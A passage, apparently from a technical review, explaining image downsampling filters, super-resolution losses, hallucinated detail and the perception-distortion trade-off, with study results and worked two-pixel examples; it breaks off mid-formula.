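Öztireli and Gross tested their filter online with 125 people. Each trial showed a photograph 400 pixels along its longer side and two versions reduced to 128 pixels, one from the new filter and the other from one of seven existing methods. Participants picked the version that better represented the large image, or said they had no preference. They could move closer to the screen but could not zoom in. The test used the same 13 natural photographs as an earlier study by Kopf and colleagues. Öztireli and Gross repeated each comparison and excluded anyone whose answers were less than 80% consistent, which left 64 participants.

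Those participants clearly preferred the new filter to every alternative, including the bicubic and Lanczos filters and the method with adaptive kernels. Plain subsampling came closest, as it had in the earlier study. On photographs where its aliasing didn't show, participants couldn't decide between it and the new filter. Subsampling copies real pixels, so it keeps the crispness of the original, which evidently mattered more to these viewers than one would expect from the sampling theorem.

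Losing nearly half the participants weakens the result somewhat. Those participants may have clicked carelessly, or many people may have no stable preference between two decent thumbnails. Öztireli and Gross say that other cut-offs did not change the results significantly. Thirteen photographs are also a small sample. Participants judged fidelity to the large image, so the study doesn't show which small picture people would have liked best if they had never seen the original.

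The filter has limits that its inventors acknowledge. It preserves noise, which ordinary filters smooth away, because it has no information about what a picture shows. It makes blurred areas look sharper than they were. It can also cause aliasing in regular patterns. When the stripes that repeat every 5 pixels are reduced fourfold, the only structure in the block averages is the faint false stripes that the box filter leaves behind, so the formula strengthens them. When stripes one pixel wide are reduced twofold, all the block averages are equal, so the program falls back on the local mean and outputs flat grey. Öztireli and Gross note that such perfect regularity is rare in photographs, where small irregularities often break up the false pattern.

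### Different uses, different small images

Downsampling can make a slightly out-of-focus photograph look sharp. This may be welcome on a web page, but it is a fault on a camera's screen, where the photographer uses the preview to check the focus. Trentacoste, Mantiuk and Heidrich (2011) mention a professional camera whose screen could show only 1.5% of the pixels it captured. In *Blur-Aware Image Downsampling*, they asked 24 observers to adjust the blur of two thumbnails until one looked just noticeably blurrier than the full-size image and the other just noticeably sharper, then took the midpoint between the two blur levels as the match.

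Trentacoste and colleagues found that images look sharper after shrinking, so a faithful thumbnail needs extra blur. Their finding is based on more than 2,100 measurements, with reductions of two, four and eight times. By their fitted formula, an original with a blur of 0.1 degrees of the visual field needs about 0.22 degrees before a fourfold reduction. The observers judged images with the same artificial blur everywhere, which are simpler than a real photograph with a sharp face and a soft background. Still, the correction is in the opposite direction to that of the SSIM-optimal filter.

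Noise can also change from a fault to useful evidence. Neural networks that rate photographs often accept only small images of a fixed size, and if shrinking removes the grain from a noisy photograph, the network can't mark it down for grain. (The choice of resizing filter also affects the Fréchet distance, a score for whole sets of generated images.) Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Perceptual Gap*, designed a method for this purpose that puts some of the lost detail back. For an image $I$, its basic step is

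$$R(I)=\mathrm{down}(I)+\mathrm{down}\big(I-\mathrm{up}(\mathrm{down}(I))\big).$$

The program shrinks the image, enlarges it again and subtracts the result from the original, which leaves the detail that shrinking removed. The program then shrinks this detail and adds it to the small image, with adjustable strength for the finest detail. When Li and colleagues used the method with an existing rating network, HyperIQA, rank correlation with human ratings on a standard set of photographs rose from 0.906 to 0.911. With another network, MANIQA, it rose from 0.930 to 0.932. Improvements this small may be partly due to chance, although both networks improved on all three sets tested.

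Sometimes an image is shrunk with the intention of enlarging it again. A messaging service may shrink a photograph to save data, and the recipient may want to enlarge it later. A natural objective for this use is to minimize the difference between the original and the enlarged result. In *Learned Image Downscaling for Upscaling using Content Adaptive Resampler*, Sun and Chen (2019) jointly trained one network to choose the kernels for shrinking and another to enlarge the small image. Their main loss was the average absolute difference between the enlarged image and the original, and no term compared the small image with a target image.

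The shrinking network unexpectedly learned to arrange vertical edges in a regular criss-cross pattern, which packed more information into fewer pixels but made the edges of the small image look jagged. The training objective did not penalize this jaggedness, so Sun and Chen added a penalty for neighbouring kernels that shifted in different directions. The small images looked better, but PSNR after fourfold enlargement fell from 33.05 to 32.82 dB on DIV2K, a standard collection of high-resolution photographs. Anyone who also wants to look at the small image would probably accept this slight loss.

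Xing, Hu and Wong (2022), in *Scale-arbitrary Invertible Image Downscaling*, put both purposes into a single loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\lVert f(I)-\hat{I}_{\text{small}}\rVert_2^2+\lVert I-\hat{I}_{\text{large}}\rVert_1.$$

The first term keeps the small image close to $f(I)$, the ordinary bicubic reduction, and the second keeps the enlarged image close to the original $I$. The network learns to store extra information for the enlargement in barely visible changes to the small image. Xing and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 1. This is a workable scalar objective for two uses at once, but it treats the bicubic version, with its soft texture, as the standard for a good small image.

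### Scoring a small image without a correct answer

Enlargement also offers a way to compare shrinking methods. Liang and colleagues shrink an image $x$, use a generative network to produce five different enlargements $\hat{x}$ that could have led to the same small image, and measure how far they are from the original. The score of a shrinking method $f$ is the average distance over many photographs:

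$$S(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}\mid x}\,[D(x,\hat{x})].$$

A lower score means more of the original was preserved. They used LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, as the distance $D$. The table compares their results with those of Sun and Chen, who trained a separate enlarging network for each shrinking method. Both columns are for DIV2K photographs reduced fourfold.

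| Shrinking method | Distance after rebuilding, lower is better (Liang and colleagues) | PSNR after enlarging, higher is better (Sun and Chen) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned for enlargement | not tested | 32.82 dB |
| Bilinear (a simple smoothing filter) | 0.129 | not tested |
| Bicubic | 0.157 | 31.04 dB |
| DPID (favours pixels that differ from their surroundings) | 0.216 | 30.53 dB |
| L0-regularised (favours strong edges) | 0.226 | 30.18 dB |
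| SSIM-optimal | 0.336 | 26.28 dB |
| Subsampling | 0.374 | not tested |

The four methods that appear in both columns rank in the same order, although the enlarging networks and the distances differed. The SSIM-optimal filter and subsampling, which did best with viewers, rank lowest. Liang and colleagues see no contradiction, because their score measures how much information survives, not how good the small image looks.

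The SSIM-optimal filter may do so badly here because different originals can produce the same output. In the worked example, its output of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 could have come from a rough surface with block averages between 0.4 and 0.6, or from a smooth one whose blocks had those four values. The enlarging network has to infer which, whereas the box filter's output at least gives it the average of every block.

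Liang and colleagues' enlarging network was trained on bicubic reductions, which might have favoured bicubic and similar filters. They repeated the comparison on portraits with a second network, trained only on full-size images, and got the same ranking. The scores vary widely between pictures, though, so the ranking holds only on average.

Without such a score, researchers have had to improvise. Ghosh (2020), in *Nonlocal Co-occurrence for Image Downscaling*, acknowledges that it is sometimes unclear which of several small images looks best, and uses no-reference scores, including NIQE, to decide. Those scores are based on statistics of full-size photographs. Liang and colleagues found that NIQE had trouble producing proper values for images smaller than 128 × 128 pixels, as many thumbnails are.

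Other researchers do use a reference image. *Structure Aware Image Downscaling* (Arjun, Mitra and Ghosh, 2025) describes a method that sharpens along edges and then restores some texture. They report a PSNR of 39.07 dB on DIV2K, against 30.47 dB for bicubic reduction, both measured against the small images supplied with that dataset. For photographs without a supplied small version, they compared their results with the output of a standard interpolation filter. In either case, the score measures how closely one program's small image matches another's. If the reference is soft, a crisper image that people would prefer gets a lower score.

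## Super-resolution: why minimising pixel error produces blur

Engineers train a program to enlarge photographs by shrinking originals and having the program rebuild them from the small images. Suppose they shrink a row of pixels by averaging neighbouring pairs, and one pixel of the small image comes out as 0.5. The original pair could have been 0 and 1, 1 and 0, 0.3 and 0.7, or 0.5 and 0.5. With 256 brightness levels, 256 different pairs have exactly that average, and two such pixels side by side could have come from 65,536 combinations.

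Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed if, for instance, more than one solution fits the data. Most of the pixel combinations that fit a small image would look like random speckle, so a program that has learned what photographs look like can discard them, but plenty remain. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) produced visibly different faces that all shrink to the same small image.

### The average of all the possible originals

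Let $y$ be the small image, $x$ the unknown original and $a$ the program's output. Unlimited training could teach a network how probable each original is, given $y$, but not which of them was the real one. The best it can do is to make the expected squared error as small as possible. Write $m=\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]$ for the posterior mean, which is the average of all originals consistent with the input, weighted by their probability. Since $x-a=(x-m)+(m-a)$,

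$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-a\rVert^2\mid y\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-m\rVert^2\mid y\big]+2\,(m-a)^{\top}\mathbb{E}[x-m\mid y]+\lVert m-a\rVert^2.$$

The middle term is zero because $m$ is the average of $x$. The first term doesn't depend on the output, so we only need to minimise the last term, which is smallest when $a=m$.

If the possible originals have hairs, leaves or bricks in slightly different places, their average is blurred. Menon and colleagues conclude that a better network design cannot bring the detail back, because the blurred image is the one that minimises the loss.

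The smallest example has two hidden pixels. They are equally likely to be (0, 1), a dark-to-light edge, or (1, 0), a light-to-dark edge.

| Output | MSE if the original is (0, 1) | MSE if it is (1, 0) | Expected MSE | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Average squared error is lowest for a flat grey pair of pixels, which never occurs among the originals. Checking that the output shrinks back to the input would not rule out the grey pair, because it averages 0.5, just as the edges do.

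Absolute error, which many engineers use instead, gives a three-way tie. If the odds shift to 60:40 in favour of the first edge, (0, 1) has the lowest expected absolute error, at 0.4 against 0.5 for the grey. At the same odds, a weak compromise, (0.4, 0.6), still has the lowest expected squared error. Absolute error can therefore produce sharp results, because its optimum at each pixel is the median rather than the mean. But the median can also erase detail. Suppose a thin bright line crosses one of three pixels, each with equal chance. Every pixel is dark two times out of three, so the output with the least expected absolute error is all black, and the line disappears. The black output has an expected error of 0.33, while guessing a position for the line gives 0.44.

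### Feature loss and adversarial loss

In *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (2016), Ledig, Theis and colleagues trained the same kind of network in two ways. SRResNet minimised squared pixel error, while SRGAN minimised a weighted sum of two different losses.

The feature loss compares the two images after passing both through VGG, an older network trained to recognise objects. At each layer, VGG turns a picture into a grid of numbers called features, which record how strongly various patterns are present at each place. If $\phi(x)$ is the grid for the original, $\phi(a)$ the grid for the output, and $W$ and $H$ the width and height of the grid, the loss is

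$$L_{\text{feature}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{u,v}\lVert\phi(x)_{u,v}-\phi(a)_{u,v}\rVert^2.$$

A single feature that measures the contrast between two neighbouring pixels shows why this helps. It is 1 for both edges in the example and 0 for the grey, so the grey now has an error of 1 and either edge, even the wrong one, has an error of 0. But a feature that could tell the two edges apart would bring the averaging back. Ren, Goyal and colleagues (2025) accordingly say in *Hallucination Score* that comparing features can reduce the blur but cannot fully remove it.

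The adversarial loss comes from a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability $D$ that a picture is an original. Training alternates between the two networks. SRGAN enlarges a batch of small images, and the discriminator's parameters change so that it assigns originals a high probability and enlargements a low one. This is ordinary two-class training with cross-entropy, like sorting cats from dogs. Then SRGAN's parameters change so as to lower

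$$L_{\text{adversarial}}=-\log D(a).$$

A discriminator trained on many edges and no flat grey pairs might give the grey a probability of 0.01 of being real, for an adversarial loss of 4.6, and an edge a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.7. The total loss is $L_{\text{feature}}+0.001\,L_{\text{adversarial}}$. The discriminator receives each picture without the small input, so only the feature loss penalises new texture for differing from this particular photograph.

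At each training step, SRGAN's total loss is a single differentiable number, as gradient descent requires. But the discriminator learns the rule for what looks real from examples, instead of using one that someone wrote down, and that rule keeps changing as the generator improves.

Ledig and colleagues asked 26 people to rate the results from 1 to 5. On Set14, a standard set of 14 images, here enlarged fourfold in width and height, every change to the loss function that lowered PSNR raised the mean opinion score.

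| Training loss | PSNR | Mean opinion score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error (SRResNet) | 28.49 dB | 2.98 |
| Features | 27.19 dB | 3.15 |
| Pixel error and adversarial | 26.92 dB | 3.43 |
| Features and adversarial (SRGAN) | 26.02 dB | 3.72 |
| Original image | – | 4.32 |

The features-only network used an earlier layer of VGG than SRGAN did, so the rows differ in slightly more than the table shows. On BSD100, a larger set of 100 photographs, SRResNet had a PSNR of 27.58 dB and a mean opinion score of 2.29. SRGAN had a PSNR of 25.16 dB, or about 75% more squared error, but a mean opinion score of 3.56. The originals scored 4.46. On a third set, with only five images, the difference in ratings between SRResNet and SRGAN was not significant.

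PSNR matches human ratings better in these results than its reputation suggests. The BSD100 comparison included seven methods without adversarial training, from pixel repetition to SRResNet, and ranking them by PSNR gives the same order as the raters did, a rank correlation of 1. Adding SRGAN, which came second to last on PSNR and first with the raters, cuts the correlation to 0.5. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* proves that a version of this conflict between accuracy and appearance exists for every distortion measure, not just squared error.

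*ESRGAN* (2018) reports that the texture details SRGAN invented often came with unpleasant artefacts. It changes the discriminator to estimate whether one image looks more real than another, rather than whether a single image looks real.

### Diffusion methods

Many of the leading super-resolution systems of 2025 and 2026 build on a diffusion model already trained to generate images from text. During training, such a model receives an image mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise. For super-resolution, it also receives the low-resolution image, which guides it as it turns pure noise into a finished picture.

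The loss for this training is usually mean squared error, the same formula that produces blur. The two-pixel example shows why the result can still be sharp. Let the noisy pair be $(1-t)x+t\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation 1 and $t$ is the share of noise. If $t$ is 0.9 and the right pixel of the noisy pair is 0.5 brighter than the left, the chance that the original was (0, 1) is 52%, and the estimate with the least squared error is (0.48, 0.52), which is nearly grey. If $t$ is 0.5, the same difference in brightness makes the chance 73% and the estimate (0.27, 0.73).

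The program moves only a little way towards each estimate before making a new one. As the noise falls, one edge becomes more and more probable, and the program finishes with that edge. Different starting noise would have led to the other edge. Minimising squared error therefore produces blur when a network has to give its whole answer in one step, but it needn't when the network can work in small steps. This is a point in favour of simple objectives, although the sharp answer still has an expected MSE of 0.5, twice that of the grey answer.

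Running many diffusion steps is slow. *Super-Resolution in the Right Latent Space* (Lei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 19 seconds per image of 512 × 512 pixels for SUPIR, a large diffusion system that takes 50 steps, and 0.1 seconds for TSD-SR, which takes one. Engineers make one-step systems by distillation, which trains a fast network to produce outputs distributed like those of a slow one. Some of the earlier problems return, however. *AlloSR²* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing one-step systems tend to produce either over-smooth pictures or unnatural artefacts.

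The reputation of adversarial methods has changed since SRGAN. *Revisiting the Perception-Distortion Trade-off with Spatial-Semantic Guided Super-Resolution* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes them as more accurate but blurrier than diffusion methods, which it says tend to invent content. To limit this, the paper's diffusion model takes as input a list of the objects recognised in the small image and their locations.

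### What people prefer now

Lei and colleagues built RAESR, a one-step, non-diffusion system. Its training loss combines absolute pixel error, a learned measure of visual difference and an adversarial term, much like SRGAN's loss. The discriminator compares the output with the original location by location, so the adversarial term encourages rich texture only where the original has some.

They then tested RAESR against four other systems on 100 randomly chosen images. Each participant saw the small input and the original, with two unlabelled enlargements below, and picked the better one. They told participants to consider both whether an enlargement matched the real scene and whether it looked sharp and natural. RAESR's average PSNR was 24.08 dB.

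| Opponent | Type | Opponent's PSNR | Votes for RAESR | Votes for opponent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-HAT-GAN | Adversarial | 25.56 dB | 163 | 26 | 26 |
| DiffBIR | Diffusion, 50 steps | 23.14 dB | 133 | 55 | 30 |
| SUPIR | Diffusion, 50 steps | 23.40 dB | 109 | 80 | 22 |
| TSD-SR | Diffusion, one step | 23.51 dB | 101 | 91 | 27 |

Real-HAT-GAN had the highest PSNR of the systems Lei and colleagues measured, but it lost to RAESR by the widest margin in the votes. The three diffusion systems also lost to RAESR, even though their PSNR was lower than RAESR's, so the votes don't simply reverse the PSNR ranking. Participants may have marked down invented detail as well as blur, because they could see the original. RAESR's lead over TSD-SR is small enough to be chance, and RAESR's developers ran the test, although they set the rules for excluding careless participants in advance.

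### Invented detail

A sharp enlargement contains detail that the small image did not determine. Researchers call this detail a hallucination when it is wrong in a way that matters. The best-known example comes from PULSE, a face enlarger by Menon and colleagues.

PULSE needs no training of its own. It uses StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a face $G(z)$, and searches for a list that makes

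$$\lVert \mathrm{down}(G(z))-y\rVert$$

as small as possible. The search ends with a face that looks realistic and shrinks to the input. From an input of 16 × 16 pixels it can produce one of 1024 × 1024, or 4,096 output pixels for every input pixel. In a milder test, with eightfold enlargement, 40 raters gave PULSE a mean opinion score of 3.60. FSRNet, a system trained for low pixel error, scored 2.77, and the original photographs 3.74. PSNR put them the other way round, with 22.01 dB for PULSE and 25.93 dB for FSRNet.

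In June 2020, someone used a public version of PULSE on a small picture of Barack Obama and got a white man's face. The input was pixelated but still recognisable, as VICE's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* noted. The result met PULSE's objective because it was a realistic face that matched the input when downsampled.

Menon and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to StyleGAN, and cite a study in which 72.6% of the faces it generated were white. The artist Mario Klingemann disagreed. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reported that he got more varied faces from the same generator and the same picture by starting the search from different points. Menon and colleagues had also tried many starting points, but saw no improvement. In either case, when the pixels don't determine a detail, something else in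 the system does, and neither the loss nor the finished picture shows that this has happened.

PULSE later carried a notice that it is unsuitable for identifying people, and that it demonstrates that face recognition from blurry images is impossible. The first claim is sound, but the second goes too far, because viewers recognised Obama in the small picture. They used what they knew about him, whereas PULSE had only a general model of faces.

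### Measuring hallucination

Ren and colleagues define hallucination as any detail in the enlargement that could not plausibly have produced the small image when shrunk, as well as any difference from the original, to the extent that a person would notice it as wrong. By this definition, different blades of grass are harmless, but feathers on a stone or a garbled word are not.

GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, scored enlargements from 1 (severe hallucination) to 5 (little or none). In an initial check on 276 images, its scores differed from the average of 11 human raters about as much as individual raters' scores did. On a set of 3,000 images, plain bicubic enlargement, which only interpolates between pixels, scored 4.67. Two diffusion systems, SeeSR and PASD, scored 2.99 and 2.54.

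For *VHA*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to compare enlargements from six generative systems with the originals, 540 pairs in all, and to rate the hallucination while ignoring sharpness and noise. PSNR had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with these ratings, and none of the other general-purpose measures they tried exceeded 0.28.

Their own measure, VHA, reached 0.62. A model that can answer questions about pictures first lists what is visible in the original, such as lettering, objects and textures, and writes a question and a short answer about each. VHA then measures how much the model's probability for the same answer drops when it is given the enlargement instead. A large drop means something has been lost or altered. VHA then repeats the process in reverse, with questions about the enlargement, to detect things that were added. The score is the sum of the two parts.

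VHA takes 101 seconds per pair of images, so Ryou and colleagues trained a small network to predict its scores in 17 milliseconds. The network agreed with people slightly better than VHA did (0.66), and because it is differentiable it can serve as a loss. They used it, together with an automatic quality score, to retrain an existing system, VOSR. On one test set, VOSR's VHA score fell from 1.02 to 0.95 (lower is better), just below the 0.99 of bicubic enlargement, and its PSNR rose from 23.77 to 24.29 dB. These improvements were measured only with automatic scores, one of which the training loss imitated. Still, they suggest that engineers can avoid a good part of today's hallucination without going back to blur.

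Some invented detail is unavoidable. In the two-pixel example, every sharp answer is wrong half the time, whatever loss the model is trained with. Better training can only remove invented detail that the small image, or general knowledge of the world, could rule out.

### When blur is the better answer

Suppose the pixels that would distinguish a 3 from an 8 on a number plate are missing, and the two digits are equally likely. An investigator who sees a smudge can look for another recording, but one who sees a crisp 8 has no reason to and will follow a false lead half the time. If a false lead is ten times as bad as having to find another recording, the crisp picture is five times as bad on average as the smudge. Someone enlarging a holiday photograph doesn't run this risk and will usually want the sharper version.

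Ledig and colleagues themselves warn that invented detail may make a method less suitable for medicine or surveillance. Ren and colleagues raise the same concern about phone cameras, where they consider altered faces and lettering worse for users than blur.

The medical evidence is thin, and some of it favours sharpness. In *An Application of Generative Adversarial Networks for Super Resolution Medical Imaging* (2019), a single radiologist rated five sets of images for how faithfully they showed edges. SRGAN was rated highest of the enlarging methods, despite having one of the lowest PSNRs. A hospital would also need to know how often doctors reach the right diagnosis from the enlarged images, because a convincing false edge could raise the rating while making a misdiagnosis more likely.

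Blur is not a reliable warning of uncertainty either, because the average of a 3 and an 8 looks like an 8 with a faint left side, which a hurried reader may take for a real 8. A system can instead show several sharp enlargements of the same input. If three of five show an 8 and two show a 3, the reader can see that the digit is uncertain, provided that the system generates the possibilities in roughly the right proportions. Those proportions can be far off, as they are in PULSE's faces.

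Some systems leave the choice to the user. Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTI*, enlarge videos of faces with a model that doesn't have to start from pure noise. It estimates how damaged the input is, as a noise share $t_{\text{pred}}$, and starts from

$$t_{\text{start}}=(1-\lambda)\,t_{\text{pred}}+\lambda.$$

If $t_{\text{pred}}$ is 0.3, setting $\lambda$ to 0 keeps most of the input and gives a more faithful face. With $\lambda$ at 1, the process no longer starts from the input, though the input still guides the later steps, and the face looks better but is less like the original. Tang and colleagues list reconstructing forensic evidence as one use for enlarging face videos. A court would have good reason to insist on a low $\lambda$ and to ask for the unprocessed recording as well.

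## Fidelity against realism: the perception-distortion trade-off and a measure that joins them

Users need a setting that trades a faithful face for a good-looking one because a program usually can't deliver both. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, by Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli, explains why. They prove that when an image has lost information, no distortion measure, existing or future, can be relied on to produce realistic results. Their proof uses a strict definition of realism, which applies to the full range of images a program might output rather than to a single picture.

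### Realism as a distance between distributions

Imagine a judge who sees one picture at a time, a real photograph in half the cases and a program's output in the other half, and has to say which it is. An ideal judge would know exactly how often each possible picture occurs in both groups, and would succeed with probability

$$p_{\text{success}}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,d_{\text{TV}}(p_X,p_{\hat X}).$$

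Here $p_X$ is the distribution of real images and $p_{\hat X}$ the distribution of outputs. The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is half the sum, over all possible images, of the absolute difference between an image's two probabilities. If the distributions are the same, the distance is 0 and even an ideal judge can only guess. If they have no image in common, it is 1 and the judge is always right.

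Blau and Michaeli define a method's realism as a distance of this kind, and their results also hold for nearly all other divergences. Realism in this sense does not depend on whether the output matches the input. A program that ignored the small image and output a random real photograph would be perfectly realistic but useless. They therefore study realism together with the average distortion between output and original.

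### Two sensible guesses with the wrong distribution

In their simplest example, the original $X$ can only be −1, 0 or 1. The program receives $Y$, which is $X$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and has to estimate $X$. Suppose −1 and 1 each occur 40% of the time and 0 occurs 20%, and $Y$ is 0.3. Then $X$ has a 25% chance of being −1, a 28% chance of being 0 and a 46% chance of being 1.

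| Method | Output for 0.3 | All outputs taken together | Ideal judge's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.21 | Spread between −1 and 1 | 100% |
| Most probable original | 1 | −1 and 1, half each | 60% |
| Random draw from the possible originals | −1, 0 or 1, with the probabilities above | 40%, 20%, 40% | 50% |

The posterior mean has the lowest squared error, but it gives values like 0.21 that no original has. Choosing the most probable original always gives a possible value, but with these probabilities it never gives 0. Whenever $Y$ is positive, 1 is more probable than 0, and whenever $Y$ is negative, −1 is. The judge can therefore tell that any 0 is real.

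The same thing happens with pictures. Blau and Michaeli added noise to images of 100 small squares, each drawn at random from 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blanks. The posterior mean produced blurred digits. As the noise grew, the most probable answer was more often a blank square, because each digit image has a prior probability of 1 in 59,400 and a blank has 1 in 11.

### What the theorems state

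A distortion measure preserves the distribution if the method with the lowest average distortion produces outputs distributed exactly like the originals. Some measures do this in particular cases. In the example, counting wrong answers would preserve the distribution if 0 never occurred and −1 and 1 were equally common, because the best guess would be 1 for positive $Y$ and −1 for negative $Y$, and each would occur half the time. A measure preserves the distribution *stably* if it does so for the given joint distribution of originals and inputs and for every other joint distribution within some small total variation distance of it.

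**Theorem 1.** If the input has lost information, no distortion measure stably preserves the distribution.

"Lost information" means that the same two or more originals are possible for every input in some set with positive total probability. The measure can be any nonnegative function that is zero when the two images are identical.

The proof starts from the fact that the best output for an input depends only on how probable the different originals are given that input, not on how often the input occurs. If some inputs become more frequent, the best output for each stays the same, but the overall distributions of originals and outputs both change. Those two distributions can stay equal through every such change only if, for each input, the outputs are distributed like the possible originals. The best method must therefore draw at random from those originals. But a random draw can have the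 lowest average distortion only if all the originals it might return tie for the lowest. A method that always returned the same one of them for a given input would then have equally low distortion, but its outputs would have the wrong distribution.

Absolute error produced such a tie in the two-pixel super-resolution example when the edges (0, 1) and (1, 0) were equally likely. If (0, 1) has a 60% chance and (1, 0) has a 40% chance, the method with the lowest expected absolute error outputs (0, 1) every time.

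**Theorem 2.** Let $\Delta$ be any distortion measure and $d$ a divergence, and let

$$P(D)=\min_{\hat X:\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D}\; d(p_X,p_{\hat X})$$

be the best realism that any method with an average distortion of at most $D$ can reach (lower is better). Then $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows. If $d$ is convex in its second argument, as total variation is, $P(D)$ is also convex.

Convexity makes the trade-off most severe at its two ends. When a method is already very accurate or very realistic, improving that quality a little more means losing a lot of the other. Blau and Michaeli prove convexity by considering a program that chooses at random between two methods. Its distortion is the average of theirs, and its divergence is at most the average of theirs.

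**Theorem 3.** For squared error, the most accurate of the perfectly realistic methods has at most twice the minimum MSE.

Doubling the MSE lowers PSNR by about 3 dB. A random draw from the possible originals reaches this bound of twice the minimum MSE. Given the input, the output and the true original are then independent draws from the same distribution. Each differs from the posterior mean by the minimum MSE on average, and because the draws are independent, these errors add. In the two-pixel example, the grey answer had an expected MSE of 0.25 and a sharp edge had 0.5.

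SRGAN's PSNR on the BSD100 photographs was 2.4 dB below that of the same network trained on pixel error, which is about the loss of accuracy the theorem would lead us to expect. The face enlarger PULSE was 3.9 dB below the low-error method it was compared with, so in principle a perfectly realistic method could have been more accurate than PULSE.

### Sixteen algorithms on one plot

To see whether real systems behave this way, Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution algorithms, published between about 2014 and 2018, on fourfold enlargement of the BSD100 photographs. They plotted NIQE, the no-reference quality score, against each of six distortion measures, including pixel error, SSIM and a distance between VGG features. In every plot, no algorithm fell in the corner for images that are both accurate and natural. Close to that corner, algorithms with lower distortion had worse NIQE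 scores, while further away the two improved together. This may explain why, in the SRGAN study, PSNR's ranking matched people's for the older methods and differed only when SRGAN was included.

The theorems show that some of the empty corner in the plot of 16 algorithms is out of reach, but not how much, and the absence of algorithms there doesn't show that the rest is unreachable. NIQE is also only a proxy for a distance between distributions. The plots do suggest that the severity of the trade-off depends on the measure, and Blau and Michaeli found it less severe for measures that capture what a picture shows than for pixel error.

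They recommend evaluating every restoration method with two numbers, one for distortion and one for realism. One method clearly beats another only if it is better on both. Many pairs of methods have no winner by this rule, and anyone who wants to rank them has to decide how much accuracy matters relative to realism.

### The exact curve for squared error

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the full curve for one pair of measures. Distortion is the MSE, and realism is the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is based on how far apart the values of two distributions lie. Pair each draw from one distribution with a draw from the other so that the average squared difference is as small as possible. The square root of that average is the distance. The lowest MSE at a distance of at most $P$ is then

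$$D(P)=D^*+\big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2.$$

$D^*$ is the minimum MSE, which the posterior mean achieves, and $P^*$ is the distance between the distribution of posterior means and that of the originals. The formula requires only finite means and variances, so it applies to photographs as well as to simple examples.

Suppose $X$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $Y$ is $X$ plus independent normal noise, also with variance 1. The posterior mean is $Y/2$, with an MSE of 0.5. Its variance is also 0.5, half that of $X$, because minimizing MSE pulls the estimate toward zero. For two normal distributions with the same mean, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the difference between the standard deviations, so $P^*=1-\sqrt{0.5}=0.293$. The formula then gives an MSE of $D(0)=0.5+0.293^2=0.586$ for perfect realism.

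| Method | Variance of outputs | Distance from the originals | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, $0.5\,Y$ | 0.5 | 0.293 | 0.5 |
| Halfway, $0.604\,Y$ | 0.729 | 0.146 | 0.521 |
| Stretched, $0.707\,Y$ | 1 | 0 | 0.586 |
| Random draw from the possible originals | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Random draw that ignores $Y$ | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |

In this example, the perfectly realistic method with the lowest error multiplies the posterior mean by 1.41, which restores the lost variance. The SSIM-optimal downsampling filter similarly raised the contrast of a small image to that of the original. Perfect realism increases the error by 17% with this method, compared with 100% for a random draw from the posterior. Halving the distance between the output and true distributions increases the error by only 4%.

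Freirich and colleagues conclude that random draws, which many recent restoration methods aim for, often lose more accuracy than realism requires. For images whose statistics are the same everywhere, a random draw is the most accurate realistic method if the input fixes some components of the image exactly and gives no information about the others. The two-pixel example met this condition because the small image gave the average of the two pixels and nothing about their difference. Most practical inputs give partial information about some components.

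They also show how to reach every point on the curve with just two methods, the most accurate one and the most accurate of those that are perfectly realistic. The program averages their outputs pixel by pixel, weighted by the balance the user wants. They tried this with EDSR, a network trained for low pixel error, and ESRGAN, an adversarial one. The blends came closer to the estimated best curve than the other 11 algorithms they tested. One blend had about the same pixel error as a version of SRGAN (18.14 against 18.08) and a better realism score. They measured realism with two automatic distances between sets of images and did not ask human raters.

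How realistic a blended image is judged to be depends on the choice of divergence. In the two-pixel example, mixing grey and an edge equally gives a weak edge, (0.25, 0.75), with an expected MSE of 0.31. By the Wasserstein distance, this is halfway from plain grey to perfect realism. But no original contains a weak edge, so an ideal judge would recognise it as fake every time. A program that chose plain grey or a full edge with equal probability would have a higher MSE, 0.375, but the judge would be right only 75% of the time. Blau and Michaeli leave open which divergence best matches human perception.

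### Realistic and consistent with the input

The stretched estimate $0.707\,Y$ counts as perfectly realistic only because the judge doesn't see $Y$. A judge who saw both $Y$ and the estimate would notice that the estimate is always the same multiple of $Y$, while real originals vary even when $Y$ is the same. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024) therefore uses a stricter measure, the Wasserstein distance $W$ between the distribution of outputs paired with their inputs and that of originals paired with their inputs. $W$ is zero only when each output is a random draw from the possible originals for its input.

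Many restoration programs are deterministic, which means they always give the same output for the same input. They can approach zero on this standard, but at a price. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which the program can magnify a change in its input (its Lipschitz constant). If information has been lost, then for all deterministic methods with $W$ below any chosen limit,

$$K\ge\frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}}-m_2,$$

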